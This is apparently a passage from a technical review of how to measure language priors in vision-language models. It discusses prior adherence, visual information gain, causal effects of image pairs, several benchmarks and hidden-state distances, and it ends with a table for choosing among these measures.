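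Ma and colleagues conclude that prior adherence does not improve with scale, but their overall figures mostly suggest that it does. In the InternVL3.5 family, adherence falls with each increase in size from 2 billion to 38 billion parameters. It also falls with size in the other families, except that the two largest InternVL3 models are nearly tied. Their conclusion may still hold for some categories of question.

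A low adherence rate does not by itself show that a model uses the picture. A model that guesses at random both with and without the picture repeats its blind answer 25% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5, but its filtered accuracy is also only 25%. Training against the prior can also make blind answers more random. One such method lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's adherence to 32.1% and raised its filtered accuracy to 61.9%. But the number of questions the model answered correctly blind rose from 147 to 385, and its score on MMMU-Pro fell from 55.9% to 41.9%.

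Visual information gain requires token probabilities, so Ma and colleagues could not compute it for the commercial models. It also depends on how extreme a model's probabilities are. If an answer's probability rises from 10% to 90%, the gain is 4.4, while a rise from 0.01% to 99.99% gives 18.4, even though the model's answer changes in both cases. Larger models may have higher gains partly because they are more confident.

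The adherence rate is one minus a flip rate whose first input has no picture. A model that always answers "France" has an adherence rate of 100% and a TCE of 0, so the two measures agree. But a model that can distinguish London from Paris in ordinary photographs and still calls a square watermelon round would have a high TCE on ordinary pairs and high adherence on ViSiP-Bench. The context DCE could be high or low in either case, because ViSiP-Bench doesn't vary the scenery around the same object.

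*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests for language priors without a blind run. Its benchmark, ViLP, has 300 questions with three generated pictures each. One picture matches the expected answer and two contradict it. For a question about a tall animal with a long neck, the expected answer is a giraffe, but a picture may show a camel. Any two of the three pictures form an answer-changing pair, so an evaluator could compute a TCE from them. People scored about 98% and GPT-4o scored 66.17%. However, each question follows a statement that points to the expected answer, so the score also reflects how easily a leading prompt sways the model.

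VLind-Bench (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses yes/no questions and scores language priors in four successive stages, which should help separate them from other causes of failure. GPT-4o scored 89.4% on it, far higher than on ViLP. The two scores are not directly comparable, but they show how much a model's apparent language prior can depend on the question format and the images.

Vo and colleagues asked neutral questions about altered logos, animals and other familiar things. Two of their results come close to a TCE and a DCE. In one test, they asked questions such as whether a picture showed an animal with four legs. The models were right on all the original pictures but on only 25.11% of the altered ones. If we pair each altered picture with its original, the models changed their answer on about 25% of pairs, which is both their TCE and their paired accuracy.

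Vo and colleagues also removed the background from the altered pictures. Counting accuracy rose by 21 points, to 38.14%, and the share of answers that matched the expected count fell by almost 41 points, to 35.12%. At least 40% of the answers must therefore have changed while the correct answer stayed the same, which would mean a high context DCE. For flags and game boards, however, the edit also changed parts of the pattern. The same models had a low TCE and a high DCE, probably because the surroundings helped them recognise the familiar object and so prompted the usual number.

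### Inside the network

All these tests look only at answers and their probabilities. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, compare a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They run each question with and without the image and measure how far apart the hidden states are at every layer:

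```
total visual integration = average of d(z with image, z without image)
                           over layers l* to L
```

Here *z* is the hidden state at the last input token, *L* is the last layer, and *d* is the cosine distance, which measures how much two vectors differ in direction. The starting layer, *l\**, is the "visual integration point", where the distance begins to grow much more for questions that require the image than for others. A low total suggests a strong language prior.

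Long and colleagues found such a layer in all 60 combinations of ten models and six datasets. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was around layers 18 to 20. On VLind-Bench, this model's total visual integration had a rank correlation of 0.72 with its correct answers, while the distances in earlier layers had one of 0.15.

This evidence is partly circular. Long and colleagues counted a question as requiring the image if removing the image changed the model's answer. The last layers determine the answer, so their hidden states must differ when the answers differ. The correlation has a similar problem, because a correct answer that contradicts the prior will usually differ from the answer given without the image. The location of the layer is more informative, since it was fairly stable across datasets for each model.

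The method doesn't require correct answers, but it requires the hidden states of every layer, so outsiders can't apply it to models they can use only through a company's interface. Low visual integration should go with a low TCE. High integration shows only that the image changed the model's internal processing, so a model that answers from the background could have both high integration and a high DCE. Some of the distance may also arise because a missing image is an unusual input. An experimenter could avoid this by comparing the hidden states for the two images of a pair.

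### Reliability on easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, some with images, in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers.

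These figures measure reliability rather than language priors specifically. For example, one question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and a model can miscount the mugs even if it has no expectation about the number.

Occasional errors raise the repeat-query baseline for a DCE. If a model has a 3% chance of error on every run of every question, its answers to two identical queries will differ almost 6% of the time.

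### Choosing a measure

| What the evaluator wants to know | Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Do the questions give their answers away? | Blind accuracy compared with chance | Questions without images |
| Does the answer change correctly when the image does? | Image TCE and paired accuracy | Answer-changing pairs |
| Does the scenery affect the answer? | Context DCE compared with the repeat-query baseline | Pairs with the same entity |
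| How much does the question alone raise an answer's score? | Natural direct effect | A separate question part, or a blind run |
| How often does the model keep its blind answer when the picture contradicts it? | Prior adherence and filtered accuracy | Unusual pictures and a blind run |
| How much does the picture raise the probability of the correct answer? | Visual information gain | Token probabilities and a blind run |
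| Where in the network does the image start to matter? | Distance between hidden states | Access to every layer |
| Does the model get easy questions right every time? | Consistency across runs and variants | Repeated runs of related questions |
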